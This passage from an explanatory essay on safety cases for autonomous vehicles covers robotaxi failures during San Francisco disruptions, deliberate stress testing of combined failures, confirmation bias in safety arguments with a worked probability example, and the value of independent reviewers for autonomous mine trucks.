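Two more disruptions in San Francisco caused problems for Waymo's robotaxis in 2026. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that cars whose batteries died in the 4 July gridlock blocked traffic for hours. In November, Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars could not get through streets flooded by a storm, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). The power cut, the 4 July gridlock and the storm are better evidence of how the fleet behaves in a disrupted city than the 82 million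 miles Waymo had driven in the Bay Area by June. They don't give a failure rate, because a fair count would also include disturbances that passed without trouble, and those rarely make the news.

If the failure mechanism is known, operators can create the disturbance deliberately and measure the system's capacity to handle it, which gives better evidence than waiting 30 years for an emergency. A mine could switch off its radio network during a quiet shift and observe what 50 stopped trucks do and how long recovery takes. A taxi company could send its remote team a surge of test requests and find the request rate at which a backlog forms.

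Testing has to include failures that occur together. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that San Francisco's power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, so cars could lose contact with the remote team when they needed it. Cyprus Mail quotes Koopman as arguing that regulators should require proof that robotaxis will handle an earthquake properly. A company can simulate losing power, communications and road access together, as might happen in an earthquake, and rehearse its staff's response.

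### Confirmation bias

Engineers writing a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, so they may look mainly for evidence that it is, and gathering more evidence may not correct this bias. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among four criticisms from researchers and practitioners. The others are a lack of guidance on building effective arguments, dependence on the regulatory culture, and difficulty expressing confidence and uncertainty.

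A large amount of evidence can still be biased. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the truck cannot stop in time on a watered road, and the supplier presents 300 successful stops, all on dry roads. A truck with the problem would be just as likely to pass these tests as one without it, so the reviewer's estimate should stay at 50%.

Suppose the supplier runs one test on a watered road that a truck with the problem would pass 5% of the time and a sound truck 99% of the time. If the truck passes, the chance that it has the problem falls from 50% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.99), or about 5%. That pass is stronger evidence than 300 passes in tests that the truck would have passed even with the problem. A reviewer can therefore ask how likely each piece of evidence would have been if the claim were false.

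Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, have responded with a more rigorous and critical form, Assurance 2.0, which they describe in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025). Reviewers can also record beside a claim the reasons it might be false, and keep each one open until evidence resolves it. For a claim about the stopping distance, these might include water, spilled oil, worn tyres and a load heavier than the data sheet allows.

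SACE partly addresses the lack of guidance with reusable argument patterns, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous. For example, a supplier to a dry mine could copy the safety case from a mine where rain keeps the dust down. The argument could be well structured and still omit the water carts needed to control dust.

The strongest defence against bias is a reviewer who gains from finding mistakes. A mine could hire one who is independent of the supplier, with access to the trucks and authority to choose the tests. The supplier would then no longer be the only party deciding what counts as a fair test. The supplier would object to the cost, and the reviewer could still miss a hazard that everyone else misses.

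Similarly, indicators from operation help because the supplier cannot choose which roads will be wet. They lose that advantage if people explain away every warning or raise the threshold whenever a truck crosses it. The mine should therefore record which claims it has withdrawn or narrowed, and why. If it has not withdrawn or narrowed any claim in a safety case during two years of new ramps, contractors and software, the most likely explanation is that nobody has tried hard to prove the case wrong.
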